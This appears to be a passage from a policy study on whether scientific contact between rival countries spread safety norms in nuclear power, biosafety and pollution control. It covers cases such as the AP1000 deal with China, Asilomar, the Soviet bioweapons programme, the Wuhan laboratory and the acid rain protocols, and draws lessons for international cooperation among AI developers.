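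Countries with reactors tend to be richer and more industrialised. After controlling for this, Miller found that countries with a power programme had about 40 percent higher odds of seeking a weapon in a given year, but the difference was not statistically significant. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. Among countries that sought weapons, 4 of 9 with a power programme got them, compared with 3 of 8 without one.

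Miller's explanation is that power reactors make a country easier to monitor and more vulnerable to sanctions. Intelligence agencies can track equipment bought abroad, and most facilities are subject to inspection. Sanctions can also cut off fuel. When Miller wrote, 31 countries ran nuclear power programmes, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. A government that wants a bomb may therefore do better to hide its work, as Israel and North Korea did. In 1983 the CIA was watching for a large power or research reactor as Iraq's likely route to a bomb, and Iraq went on to acquire enrichment technology largely unnoticed.

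This doesn't refute Fuhrmann. Miller deliberately left out research reactors and training, and considers it almost true by definition that general nuclear know-how is linked to weapons. There have also been so few weapons programmes that Miller could have missed a moderate effect.

Other studies suggest that the kind of help matters. In 2014 Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that countries receiving technical help from the IAEA with the fuel cycle, which covers making and reprocessing reactor fuel, were more likely to pursue weapons. Selection is a problem here too. Matthew Kroenig has linked the spread of weapons to sensitive help, meaning bomb designs and the technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. The case against that sort of help is much stronger than the case against supplying reactors.

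### The AP1000 agreement with China

China already had nuclear weapons when the American company Westinghouse began selling it a new reactor, the AP1000. Washington worried that China would gain as an industrial and naval competitor. Reactor sales are commerce, so they fall outside engagement as defined here. But the AP1000's main attraction is a safety feature that cools the reactor for three days after an accident without electric power. Nobody could give China that feature without also giving it a commercially valuable reactor.

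American conditions on nuclear trade changed China's conduct. In 1996 the United States learned that a Chinese state company had sold Pakistan ring magnets, which are parts for machines that enrich uranium. Washington insisted on better export controls before American companies could do nuclear business in China, and American experts then helped write the rules. Pan credits this pressure and help with ending China's transfers to nuclear facilities that were not open to inspection. China has since used the same export control system to threaten the United States with restrictions on rare earths.

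In 2006 the US government endorsed a deal to supply China with both AP1000 reactors and the technology to make them. China became the first country to build the AP1000 and now operates more of them than the United States does. It is also building its own version, the CAP1000. Lessons from construction in China helped the builders of two AP1000s in the US state of Georgia.

China also acquired nuclear technology it had not bought. In 2014 the United States indicted Chinese military hackers for stealing AP1000 design specifications and Westinghouse's negotiating plans. Two years later it indicted China General Nuclear, a state company, and one of its employees for illegally obtaining American nuclear know-how. The employee pleaded guilty. Ford added that Chinese institutes were using Western nuclear software to design reactors for ships. In October 2018 the United States heavily restricted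 nuclear exports to China.

Hopes of selling reactors had made it harder for the US government to act earlier. In 2015, American officials defended a new nuclear agreement as a way to manage the risk of military diversion, while the industry expected it to lead to dozens of reactor sales (The Foreign Service Journal, 2026).

Pan rejects the idea that China's progress came mainly from theft, because China acquired much of the technology through formal agreements. The correction is fair, but it does little to reassure critics of engagement. If most of the transfer was legal, better security against hackers would not have prevented it.

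### Exposure, inspection and the kind of knowledge

Rees's mechanism depends on companies suffering together when one of them fails. Reactor operators do suffer together, and most also have little to gain from each other's trouble. In 1979 most American utilities had local monopolies, and a Soviet plant could not take customers from an Ohio plant. Companies that design and sell reactors do compete, and the thefts from Westinghouse were in that part of the industry.

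A disaster at one AI developer could bring strict laws on all of them. But AI developers also sell similar products to the same customers, who might switch to a competitor after a small accident. Peer pressure should therefore be weaker among AI developers than among reactor operators, at least until an accident hurts the whole industry. INPO and WANO each began only after such an accident.

Inspection made a difference both to reactor safety and to whether civil nuclear aid helped weapons programmes. INPO's teams inspect plants whose owners can't easily do without insurance, and IAEA inspectors visit reactors whose owners need foreign fuel. India's research reactor had no such inspections. Civil nuclear suppliers also keep some influence after a sale because a reactor needs fuel and parts for decades, whereas an AI developer that teaches a rival a technique has nothing comparable to withhold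 later.

Nuclear knowledge also varies in how far it serves safety alone. Better shift handovers help a plant avoid accidents and bring nobody much closer to a bomb, whereas extracting plutonium from used fuel gives a country bomb material directly. Training is harder to classify, since an engineer who learns to run a reactor safely also learns how reactors work. In AI, a procedure for reporting accidents is like the shift handover, while reinforcement learning from human feedback is more like the AP1000 reactor, because the improvement in safety comes as part of a better product.

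## Biosafety: Asilomar, the Soviet weapons programme and laboratories in China

Biology is harder to police than nuclear technology. A nuclear reactor is hard to hide, and an inspector can usually tell its purpose, whereas the same biological equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon, and the buildings look alike from outside. Even so, biologists have tried for half a century to spread safety norms across borders, mostly by talking to one another.

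### The pause of 1974 and the Asilomar conference

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a common gut bacterium. In June 1971 a colleague, Bob Pollack, telephoned to object because the virus might cause cancer in people. Berg gave up the experiment a few months later, according to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025).

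In July 1974 Berg and other leading American biologists published a letter asking scientists worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiment. The first could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would put DNA from animal viruses into material that could infect bacteria. No law backed the request, and nobody inspected laboratories for compliance.

Some Europeans suspected that the American moratorium was a trick. Charles Weissmann, who directed a molecular biology institute in Zürich, recalled hearing that the Americans were setting up a "closed shop", where they would keep exploring recombinant DNA while the moratorium kept everyone else out. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, found the remark in an interview from May 1975. The warning on Chinese social media that AI safety talks could be used to contain China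 expresses much the same fear.

In February 1975 about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should follow the pause. Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, describes them as mostly American scientists, along with company and government representatives and 16 journalists. Almost a third came from abroad. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside the lab. All but a few also agreed that some experiments were too dangerous to do with the containment then available.

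The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the Asilomar recommendations into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines were not law, but a university that ignored them could lose its grants. They did not bind private companies. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, found that they had cloned a rat insulin gene using material that NIH had not yet certified. They said they destroyed the clones and started again, even though they were racing other laboratories. They appear to have accepted a delay to comply, though they also had reason to fear losing their funding.

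The guidelines reached Western Europe largely through a private association of scientists, the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO). Two of its advisers, John Tooze and Sydney Brenner, closely followed the American drafting meetings. In February 1976 EMBO's advisory committee recommended the American guidelines for all of Western Europe except Britain, which was writing its own. Many of the committee's members also sat on their national committees, where they could argue for the guidelines.

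This is unusually good evidence that contact spread a safety norm. Minutes and letters show who carried the text from one place to another, and the Europeans borrowed the details as well as the general idea. But the countries were allies, and their scientists all wanted the research to go ahead.

Contact also limited how strict the rules could be. The committee regarded the American guidelines as "the upper limit of stringency necessary", and Weissmann wrote to NIH that the evidence did not justify tightening them. A science journalist at the time called EMBO's influence a kind of "veto power", and EMBO later helped get the guidelines relaxed. The relaxation may have been reasonable, since EMBO had also begun experiments to measure the supposed dangers, but rivals who coordinate their safety rules share an interest in keeping them light.

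### The subject left off the agenda

The participants at Asilomar discussed accidents but not biological weapons, because the organisers had excluded the subject. In his opening remarks, the biologist David Baltimore called recombinant DNA "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare" and then said the meeting was not designed to deal with that question.

One working group at Asilomar wanted a statement urging an international treaty against altering microbes for military use. The organisers left it out, and Baltimore explained that some participants saw this as a question of free inquiry. Decades later he admitted he had naively believed that everyone was complying with a treaty that already banned such weapons, according to Jacobsen (2026), in *Read an excerpt from Annie Jacobsen’s Biological War*.

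Soviet scientists attended the Asilomar meeting. A photograph held by the National Library of Medicine shows the head of their delegation, A. A. Bayov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, talking with another researcher. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) reports that the Soviet Union sent three internationally respected scientists who hid their links to its weapons work. Another Soviet biologist, Alexander Goldfarb, appealed to the participants to support his right to leave the country, but they ignored him.

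### A weapons programme that grew after the treaty

Baltimore had in mind the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty that the Soviet Union signed in April 1972 and that came into force in March 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union was starting to expand its own programme when it signed, an extreme case of policy decoupled from practice.

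Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas published the fullest history of the programme in 2012, after interviewing about a dozen of its former scientists. Russian archives on the subject remain closed, so much about the government's motives is uncertain. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) places the decision to expand the programme between 1969 and 1971. That was before the treaty and well before the 1975 Asilomar conference, which could at most have reversed the decision.

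The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov seems to have been the Soviet weapons programme's most effective advocate. Soviet biology had fallen far behind after decades in which the state persecuted geneticists. Former weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that Ovchinnikov used the promise of new weapons to win money and influence. He supposedly said that the Party's leaders would not pay for ten new medicines, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Even if the quotation is apocryphal, the account counts against the hope that scientists will restrain their governments, because in it a leading scientist persuaded the government to go further.

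The Soviet weapons programme eventually employed about 65,000 people at 40 to 50 sites, according to Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, which draws partly on interviews with more than 100 Soviet weapons scientists. The programme's scientists used genetic engineering to make known diseases deadlier and harder to treat.

The Soviet programme depended on techniques that Western biologists had invented and openly published, and it also benefited from American disclosures about weapons. The 2012 history found that one Soviet bomblet closely resembled an American design that the United States had declassified, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Neither kind of transfer required a safety meeting. A critic of engagement can fairly cite the Soviet case as evidence against scientific openness in general, but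 it provides little evidence that the safety talks leaked anything important.

### Why contact did not prevent or reveal it

Contact did little to reduce Soviet distrust. President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and in August 1972 a Soviet team led by the health minister visited former weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres. The minister complained that the visit was superficial. Later, at mandatory security briefings, officials told Soviet weapons scientists that the Americans were still making biological weapons.

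In the late 1960s the United States fed the Soviet Union false information implying that there was a secret American weapons programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced a suspicion Soviet leaders already held. A visit from friendly American scientists could hardly outweigh messages from American intelligence services.

The programme's secrecy made it very hard for foreign colleagues to detect. Most recruits thought they were doing ordinary research on viruses or bacteria. Smithson describes several levels of clearance above that. Officials told scientists at the second level that the work was purely defensive, and scientists learned that it was offensive only at the third. Few knew the full purpose of their institute, and only a handful of the most trusted could travel abroad. A Western biologist at a conference was therefore likely to meet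 either a scientist who knew nothing about the weapons work or one whom the security service trusted to lie about it.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk because staff had not replaced a filter, and it killed dozens of people downwind. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented this false account to American scientists in Washington, and the contact made it more believable. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade Nixon to give up biological weapons, found it plausible.

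Meselson also helped to correct it. In 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, he worked with Russian investigators to map the victims' graves, as Statecraft's *How to catch a lab leak* recounts. The victims' locations pointed to a leak from the military site. The scientists were about as skilled in 1988 as in 1992, but in 1992 they could go to the city and question families.

Western governments learned most about the programme from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 while on a trip to France. Soviet leaders then invited British and American experts to selected sites, where staff had removed evidence and memorised cover stories. The experts still noticed test chambers and containment equipment that did not fit their hosts' account. Smithson writes that the British and American governments then failed to apply enough pressure to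 shut the programme down.

Soviet weapons scientists adopted some laboratory safety measures. Many of their buildings had airlocks, filtered air and protective suits with their own air supply. Nobody needed to persuade them, because they did not want to infect themselves. The Sverdlovsk leak showed that even this motive did not guarantee careful maintenance.

### Grants for former weapons scientists

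When the Soviet Union broke up, its laboratories lost most of their funding. About fifty biological centres had worked wholly or partly on weapons, and thousands of their scientists lost their jobs or much of their work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons*. Western governments feared that some of these scientists would sell their skills to countries such as Iran and North Korea, so in 1992 they joined Russia in founding the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research.

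*Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, published by Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber in 2005, reports a survey of 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists. Roughly 20 percent said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Scientists with Western grants were significantly less likely to consider it, and Ball and Gerber concluded that the assistance worked.

The result is encouraging, but it has two weaknesses. The survey measured what scientists said they would consider, and those receiving American money had a reason to give answers Americans would like. The grants also went to scientists who had applied and been selected, and they may already have been better connected in the West and so less interested in moving to North Korea. Assigning grants at random would have fixed the second weakness, but any government was unlikely to withhold money from weapons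 scientists for an experiment.

Even if the grants worked as Ball and Gerber believed, they worked mainly by changing what scientists stood to lose. That is closer to a conditional reward than to persuasion, and the effect might not last after the funding ends. Grants could also miss some of the ways knowledge spread. Parrish and Robinson (2000) warned that scientists could pass on weapons skills without emigrating, by training foreign students in their own country. In 1998 the Russian government closed one such course for Iranians in St Petersburg.

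Russia left the science centre in 2015. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates*, written while Russia was preparing to leave, linked the decision to Russian scientists' loss of political influence. These scientists had benefited most from the contact but could no longer protect it.

### The French-built laboratory in Wuhan

In 2004, after the SARS outbreak of 2003, France agreed to help China build a laboratory at the Wuhan Institute of Virology for the most dangerous viruses, such as Ebola. These laboratories, known as P4 or biosafety level 4, have the strictest containment. French defence officials objected that the Chinese army might copy the design.

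France tried to make safety norms part of the agreement. China promised to strengthen its laws on handling dangerous microbes, drawing on French rules, and to keep an inventory of its virus strains. A joint committee would help choose the research and review it every year. At the opening in February 2017, the French prime minister said France would support China in responding to new diseases. About fifty French scientists were to take part, with a budget of one million euros over five years.

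Laske and Massey found in *The strange saga of how France helped build Wuhan's top-security virus lab* (2020) that none of them ever took up a post there. The joint committee had last met in June 2016, before the laboratory opened. Hervé Raoul, who ran the equivalent laboratory in Lyon, had accepted a seat on a scientific council for the Wuhan centre, but to his knowledge the council never met. He had visited the building several times but had never seen it in operation.

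French training was modest too. The Lyon laboratory trained six Chinese researchers in 2009 and three more in 2015 and 2016, each for three weeks. A high-containment laboratory in Galveston, Texas, also helped Wuhan staff. In January 2018 American diplomats reported that the new Wuhan laboratory still had a serious shortage of trained technicians and investigators. Nine people with three weeks' training each were unlikely to pass on much of the tacit knowledge that high-containment work requires.

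It is not clear who was to blame. One French official said that managers had "nothing to put on the table" if China ignored the guarantees. But Alain Mérieux, the businessman who led the French side of the project, complained in about 2010 of French incompetence, and a senior French diplomat largely agreed. Roselyne Bachelot, a former health minister, said she did not know whether China had shut France out or France had lost interest. French officials also refused repeated Chinese requests for virus strains, which probably strained relations.

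China issued a major regulation on laboratory safety in November 2004, a month after signing the agreement, but the agreement may not have been the cause. SARS had escaped from a Beijing laboratory that spring, infecting several people and killing one, which gave the government a strong reason to act regardless of what it had promised France.

The capability transfer is much easier to see, because France helped deliver a working laboratory. As with the AP1000 reactor, the safety feature and the valuable product were inseparable. Containment protects the staff and the city, and also lets scientists study viruses they could not otherwise handle. France had most of its influence before it handed over the building, but most of the promised cooperation was due afterwards.

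The United States later tried to use money as leverage. NIH had helped fund research at the Wuhan institute through an American nonprofit, and after the pandemic began it asked for laboratory notebooks and other records. The institute did not supply them, and in 2023 the US government barred it from federal funding for ten years. The ban enforced a rule, but the institute still did not supply the records. The origin of COVID-19 remains disputed, and this failure of cooperation cannot settle it.

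### He Jiankui and the rules on gene editing

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. He had earned his doctorate at Rice University in Texas and then worked at Stanford. Three years before the announcement, an international summit in Washington co-hosted by the Chinese Academy of Sciences had declared that such an attempt would be irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society.

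He knew the norm well. He had discussed the ethics of gene editing at length with American scholars, and he published a list of ethical principles for the field in a journal the same week as his announcement. The journal later retracted the list, partly because he had not disclosed his own experiment.

Several American scientists knew something of He Jiankui's plans. Matthew Porteus of Stanford said he had strongly advised against them. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate, learned of the pregnancy by email in April 2018, replied that he disapproved, and asked not to hear more. Stanford investigated its staff and cleared them, finding they had raised serious concerns with He Jiankui. None of these scientists warned the public. Michael Deem, He Jiankui's former supervisor at Rice, faced a university investigation over reports that he had taken part in the project.

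Private disapproval from people he respected did not stop He. It may even have been counterproductive, if he took their public silence as tolerance. The scientists had no obvious body to report him to, and at least one of them believed that a Chinese hospital had approved the work. A Chinese court later found that the approval documents were forged.

Public exposure had a much greater effect. More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned the experiment within a day or so. In December 2019 the court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. From March 2021, China made it a crime to implant gene-edited human embryos, punishable by up to seven years in prison. In 2024 new ethical guidelines ruled out clinical research that edits human embryos, eggs or sperm.

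Knight and Singer treat these rules as an encouraging precedent for AI. China had already prohibited such experiments in 2003, but with weak penalties, so the new rules mainly changed enforcement. The scandal embarrassed the government in front of the world's leading geneticists, who were gathering in Hong Kong that week for another summit. Because of years of contact, Chinese and foreign critics could condemn He by the same standard. Without that contact, China would probably still have punished him, though perhaps its rules would have been less detailed. The state also gave up little by adopting the rules, because no important Chinese industry depended on editing embryos.

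### From the Tianjin guidelines to mirror bacteria

Tianjin University wrote the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines of July 2021 with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in Baltimore and a network of national science academies, after consulting scientists from about twenty countries. They finished the guidelines while the Chinese and American governments were trading accusations about the pandemic.

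The guidelines contain ten principles for scientists and their institutions, on matters such as training, obeying the law and considering possible misuse before publishing. They grew out of an earlier Chinese proposal, which Pakistan joined, for a model code under the Biological Weapons Convention. The cooperation therefore turned a Chinese initiative into something Americans could also support, and did not require overcoming Chinese resistance to a foreign text.

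In the terms used for AI developers, this is adoption in words. The guidelines are voluntary and name no inspector, and most are too general for a breach to be obvious. A university could point to a training course as evidence that it follows them. It would be stronger evidence of adoption if a laboratory changed or dropped an experiment because of them.

Something closer to that has happened with mirror-image bacteria. Many biological molecules can exist in a left-handed or right-handed form, and living things use almost entirely one of the two. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such an organism might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and that natural predators might not control it. They thought building one was at least a decade away, and recommended that nobody try unless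 strong new evidence showed it to be safe.

The group included several researchers who had once hoped to make mirror cells. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, gave up her work on them. It also included scientists based in China, among them Weiwen Zhang of Tianjin University, who had worked on the Tianjin guidelines. A Chinese laboratory therefore can't easily dismiss the group's warning as an American attempt to hold China back.

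Scientists agree less on where research should stop. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in Hangzhou leads one of the most advanced laboratories making mirror-image molecules, which could become long-lasting drugs. In 2025 Zhu argued in *Nature* that mirror organisms remain a very distant prospect and that research on the molecules should continue. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester that year to discuss which steps towards a mirror cell should be off limits.

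Adamala gave up a line of research, but most laboratories have so far given up little by following the norm, because nobody can yet make a mirror bacterium. Agreeing early helps because few people yet have money or careers at stake. Nobody knows whether the agreement would survive if a laboratory came within a year of making one.

### Contact where nobody can inspect

Inspectors can uncover a hidden biological weapons programme under some conditions. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors entered Iraq, which had hidden a weapons programme inside ordinary-looking laboratories. By 1995 they had gathered enough evidence to force Iraq to admit producing biological weapons agents. But Iraq had just lost a war and was under sanctions. No one could have imposed such inspections on the Soviet Union or is likely to impose them on American or Chinese AI developers. Those developers' unreleased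 models are also at least as hard to see from outside as a closed laboratory.

Contact can partly make up for this if it lets people see the other side's work first-hand. Fifty French scientists working at the Wuhan laboratory for five years would have learned far more about its safety than any delegation on a tour, even if they weren't inspectors. An AI developer that wants to know how a rival tests its models would likewise learn more from a year-long staff exchange than from an annual conference. A rival with something to hide would probably refuse, so a refusal would be some evidence of concealment, although the rival might also refuse in order to protect trade secrets.

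People who learn of dangerous research also need a way to report it. The scientists in whom He Jiankui confided had a norm to appeal to, a friendship with him and his email address, but no agreed procedure for reporting a colleague in another country. Rival AI laboratories could agree in advance whom a researcher should tell about a dangerous experiment and how that researcher would be protected. Such a procedure depends on someone being free to speak, and Soviet weapons scientists were not.

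## Environmental science between rivals: acid rain, air pollution and climate

Pollution is easier to detect from abroad than a weapons laboratory. Norwegian scientists could measure British sulphur in Norwegian rain without visiting a British power station. Rival governments have also studied pollution together since the 1970s, leaving a long record of what joint science changed.

Governments can agree on facts without agreeing to act. They may accept that sulphur from one country's chimneys kills fish in another's lakes and still refuse to cut emissions. Agreement on facts has succeeded when a government that used to dispute a finding starts using the same figures as its critics. An agreement to act succeeds only if emissions fall further than they would have without it, which is the harder test that Downs and colleagues set for treaties.

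### Marine scientists around the Mediterranean

In 1975 governments around the Mediterranean adopted a joint plan to study and reduce pollution of the sea. Its members came to include Egypt, Syria and Israel, which had fought a war in 1973, and Greece and Turkey, which had nearly fought one in 1974. Haas drew on this case for his theory of epistemic communities. In a 1989 study he described how marine scientists, supported by the United Nations Environment Programme, gained a larger role in their governments and then pushed for stricter controls.

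In the early 1970s Algeria's president said he was against improving the environment if it meant less bread for Algerians, but his government came to support the plan after marine scientists gained influence in the administration. Frantzi, in *Theoretical perspectives on international environmental regime effectiveness*, summarises Haas's wider finding that countries with strong scientific experts participated more deeply in the plan and became its strongest supporters. Support also grew as the dominance of France, the region's leading power, declined, which counts against another explanation Haas considered, that France had imposed the plan.

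The pattern has a selection problem, because a government that appoints marine scientists may already care about the sea. Kütting, an international relations scholar, objects that cooperation does not necessarily make the water cleaner. The 1980 protocol on pollution from land listed substances to control but set no emission limits. Its drafters based the list on European Community law and similar rules for the north-east Atlantic, so the plan's own research contributed little.

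That research was slow to produce agreed facts. Governments had chosen 13 projects by 1976 but completed only two. Kütting, citing a later book by Haas, reports that France blocked funding for studies that might have weakened its position in the negotiations on land-based pollution.

Frantzi and Lovett (2008), in *Is science the driving force in the operation of environmental regimes?*, examined the plan's monitoring data and documents, interviewed scientists, and concluded that Haas's theory explains how the plan began but not how it operated later. Experts brought hostile governments together and built up marine research in countries that had almost none. There is much less evidence that the experts got those governments to cut pollution. Specific limits and deadlines for pollution from land came only with a programme begun in 1997.

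### Measuring acid rain on both sides of the Iron Curtain

In the 1960s scientists began to link sulphur dioxide from continental Europe to acid lakes in Scandinavia. Several governments doubted that the pollution could do so much damage so far away. In *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?*, Isaksen (2018) writes that studies from 1972 to 1977 confirmed the link and brought a broader scientific consensus. In 1979 countries from both blocs signed a convention on cross-border air pollution.

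The Soviet Union had other reasons to take part. In 1975 its leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had proposed East-West conferences on the environment, more to keep up the easing of Cold War tension than to protect Scandinavian lakes.

The convention supported a shared monitoring programme called EMEP, though it set no targets for cutting pollution. Stations in both blocs measured air and rain, and modelling centres in Oslo and Moscow calculated where each country's pollution landed. However, the Soviet Union reported emissions only for its European territory.

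Governments were more willing to measure pollution than to cut it. By 2004, the protocol that paid for monitoring had 41 parties, but the 1985 protocol that required cuts in sulphur had 22 (Aakvik and Tjøtta 2007, *Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air?*). This comparison slightly exaggerates the difference, because a newer sulphur agreement had followed the 1985 one by then.

The monitoring results went into RAINS, a computer model that researchers built in the 1980s at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna. The United States and the Soviet Union had helped to found the institute in 1972. RAINS combined each country's emissions with the paths of the wind, the cost of cleaner technology, and the critical load, which is the amount of acid that soils and lakes can absorb without visible harm.

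An invented example shows why the model led to unequal cuts. Suppose country A emits 100 units of sulphur and 20 percent of it falls on a group of lakes. Country B emits 50 units, and 60 percent falls there. The lakes receive 0.2 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 50 units, but their critical load is 35. To remove the extra 15 units, either A would have to cut its emissions by 75 units or B would have to cut its emissions by 25. If each unit costs the same to remove, B should cut its emissions, even though A emits more.

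Negotiators used this approach in the second sulphur protocol, signed in Oslo in 1994. Germany promised to cut its emissions by 87 percent and Greece by only 4 percent, according to Patt, in *Transboundary Air Pollution*. Governments seldom accept such unequal burdens because of a shared model, so this is good evidence that they agreed on the facts. The Cold War was over by then, but the monitoring and the model both began before it ended.

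The Oslo agreement is weaker evidence that governments made sacrifices. Finus and Tjøtta found that its targets were very close to the cuts in a simulation where each country reduced emissions only as much as its own interest justified, given what the others were doing. Governments may have learned from the model used in the negotiations where their interests lay, without being persuaded to go any further.

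Facts about damage at home seem to have had the most effect. West Germany resisted international controls on sulphur until 1982, when it began to support them amid reports that its own forests were dying.

### Did the Helsinki Protocol cut sulphur?

The 1985 Helsinki Protocol was the first agreement under the convention to require emission cuts. Each member had to reduce its sulphur emissions "or their transboundary fluxes" by at least 30 percent from the 1980 level by 1993, according to the text published by InforMEA. The option to reduce fluxes suited the Soviet Union, which could comply by sending less pollution across its western border.

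Most members reported meeting the target. Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, asked whether the protocol was the reason. They studied 19 European countries from 1980 to 1994 and accounted for governments choosing whether to join. Countries that ratified had cut their emissions significantly, but the protocol itself had "no discernible effect".

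Both findings can be true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that members' emissions fall from 100 to 60 while non-members' fall from 100 to 70. Members cut 10 more than non-members, and the protocol might explain that difference. But if members' emissions were already falling faster before anyone signed, by enough to produce the same difference, the protocol had no effect on emissions. Emissions did fall in at least one country outside the protocol. Britain refused to sign, and its sulphur emissions still fell by about a third between 1980 and 1993.

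Later researchers disagreed about whether the protocol had reduced emissions. Aakvik and Tjøtta estimated in their 2007 draft that it had. Isaksen reports that they found no significant effect in the published 2011 version, which allowed each country its own straight or curved trend.

Isaksen thinks those trends absorbed much of the real effect, and so tried another method. The study compares each member with a "synthetic" twin, a weighted mix of countries outside the protocol whose emissions followed a similar path in the 1970s. The estimated effect is the difference between the member's emissions and its twin's after 1980.

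| Study | Countries | Estimated effect of the protocol on sulphur |
|---|---|---|
| Ringquist and Kostadinova | 19 European | None discernible |
| Aakvik and Tjøtta, 2007 draft | 30 European | About 3 percent a year |
| Isaksen, counting from 1980 | Members outside most of the Eastern bloc, compared with countries worldwide | Emissions 22 percent lower after ten years |
| Isaksen, counting from 1987 | The same | Small and not statistically significant |

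The starting date matters so much because the whole gap had opened by about 1985, when countries had only just become able to sign the protocol. It came into force in 1987. Isaksen argues that governments started cutting emissions early because they expected an agreement to follow the 1979 convention, but acknowledges that countries whose emissions were already falling may have been more inclined to ratify. France fits the second explanation well. Its sulphur emissions fell because it was building nuclear power stations to reduce its dependence on imported oil.

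The 22 percent figure is also weak evidence about rivals, since it comes mainly from Western countries. Isaksen leaves out the Soviet Union, Germany and most of the Eastern bloc, because the upheaval after communism would have hidden any effect of the protocol.

The evidence is better for the 1988 protocol on nitrogen oxides, under which members agreed to return to their 1987 emissions by the end of 1994. Because the baseline is 1987, much less of the change can have come before the negotiations. Isaksen finds that members' emissions were 11 percent below their twins' after five years, close to the roughly 2 percent a year that Bratberg and colleagues had estimated earlier. An undemanding agreement can therefore change governments' behavior somewhat, at least when they are friendly with each other.

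### Publishing a rival's pollution without its consent

In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing installed an air monitor and began posting hourly readings on Twitter. The monitor measured fine particles, which can reach deep into the lungs. The city did not then report fine-particle levels to the public. Chinese officials asked the embassy to stop, and in 2012 a vice-minister said that embassies publishing such readings were breaking diplomatic law, but the embassy kept posting them.

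China added fine particles to its national air standard in 2012 and began publishing hourly readings from 74 cities in January 2013. The US embassy's own air readings may have contributed to these changes, but Chinese citizens were also campaigning for better data, and people could see the smog for themselves.

Jha and La Nauze (2022), in *US Embassy Air Quality Tweets Led to Global Health Benefits*, could test the idea better because the United States later installed more than 50 monitors around the world. They compared places according to whether and when a monitor was installed. They used satellite data on pollution, so the comparison did not depend on host governments' statistics and could cover the years before each monitor. They estimate that the monitors reduced fine-particle concentrations by 2 to 4 micrograms per cubic metre. For comparison, the World Health Organization recommends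 an annual average of no more than 5.

In the median city, they value the resulting fall in early deaths at $127 million for 2019. CREA's *U.S. embassy AQ data halt* gives a value of $465 million, with 895 deaths avoided, assuming the whole city benefits. The monitors also "easily paid for themselves", according to an outside expert quoted by Schoenberger, because cleaner air reduced the hardship pay the State Department owed its diplomats.

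The study can't completely rule out selection, because embassies may have asked for monitors when pollution was unusually bad and might have eased without them. Many of the host countries were also on good terms with the United States, so the average result may not apply to a rival.

Publishing measurements can work without the host government's consent because it doesn't require persuading that government directly. Residents can use the readings to protect themselves and to complain, and the same expert presumes that residents' awareness led local officials to act. Anyone with a sensor can check the readings, so a government gains little by calling them propaganda. Officials can also act without attending a foreign workshop or admitting that they learned anything there.

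Something similar happened with CFC-11, an ozone-damaging gas banned by the Montreal Protocol. In 2019 scientists reported in *Nature* that stations in South Korea and Japan had detected new emissions from eastern China, mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. China had already begun inspecting factories after earlier reports, and the emissions soon fell sharply. In this case Chinese officials were enforcing a rule China had long accepted, which probably made the evidence harder to dismiss.

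The embassy programme depended on the American government's willingness to continue it, and in March 2025 the United States suspended public access to the readings. Achanta and Aung (2025) report in *Air quality indicators* that a health journal withdrew its acceptance of their paper on five Indian cities because other researchers could no longer see the data. According to CREA, some countries now have no air quality data.

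An AI laboratory could similarly test a rival's open-weight model and publish the results, and the rival's customers could repeat the tests. It could not test a model that the rival uses only internally, because there would be nothing to measure from outside the company.

### Chinese climate scientists and the IPCC

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, asks scientists to assess published research, and governments then approve each summary line by line. Chinese scientists helped lead this work as co-chairs of the group on the physical science of climate for the reports of 2001, 2007, 2013 and 2021.

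Line-by-line approval makes it awkward for governments to reject the findings later, but it also lets them weaken the findings beforehand. In April 2007 China and Saudi Arabia objected to a statement of "very high confidence" that climate change was already affecting natural systems, and delegates agreed on softer wording. Still, China's government accepts the basic science, and in 2006 it published its own national assessment of climate change.

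Jost Wübbeke's 2013 study, *China's Climate Change Expert Community*, examines how such experts influence policy at home. Chinese climate scientists and economists do research for ministries, sit on advisory committees and join the delegations that negotiate abroad. These roles give them the access that premise 1 of the argument for engagement requires. They also make them dependent on the state, which decides whose research to fund and whose advice to hear.

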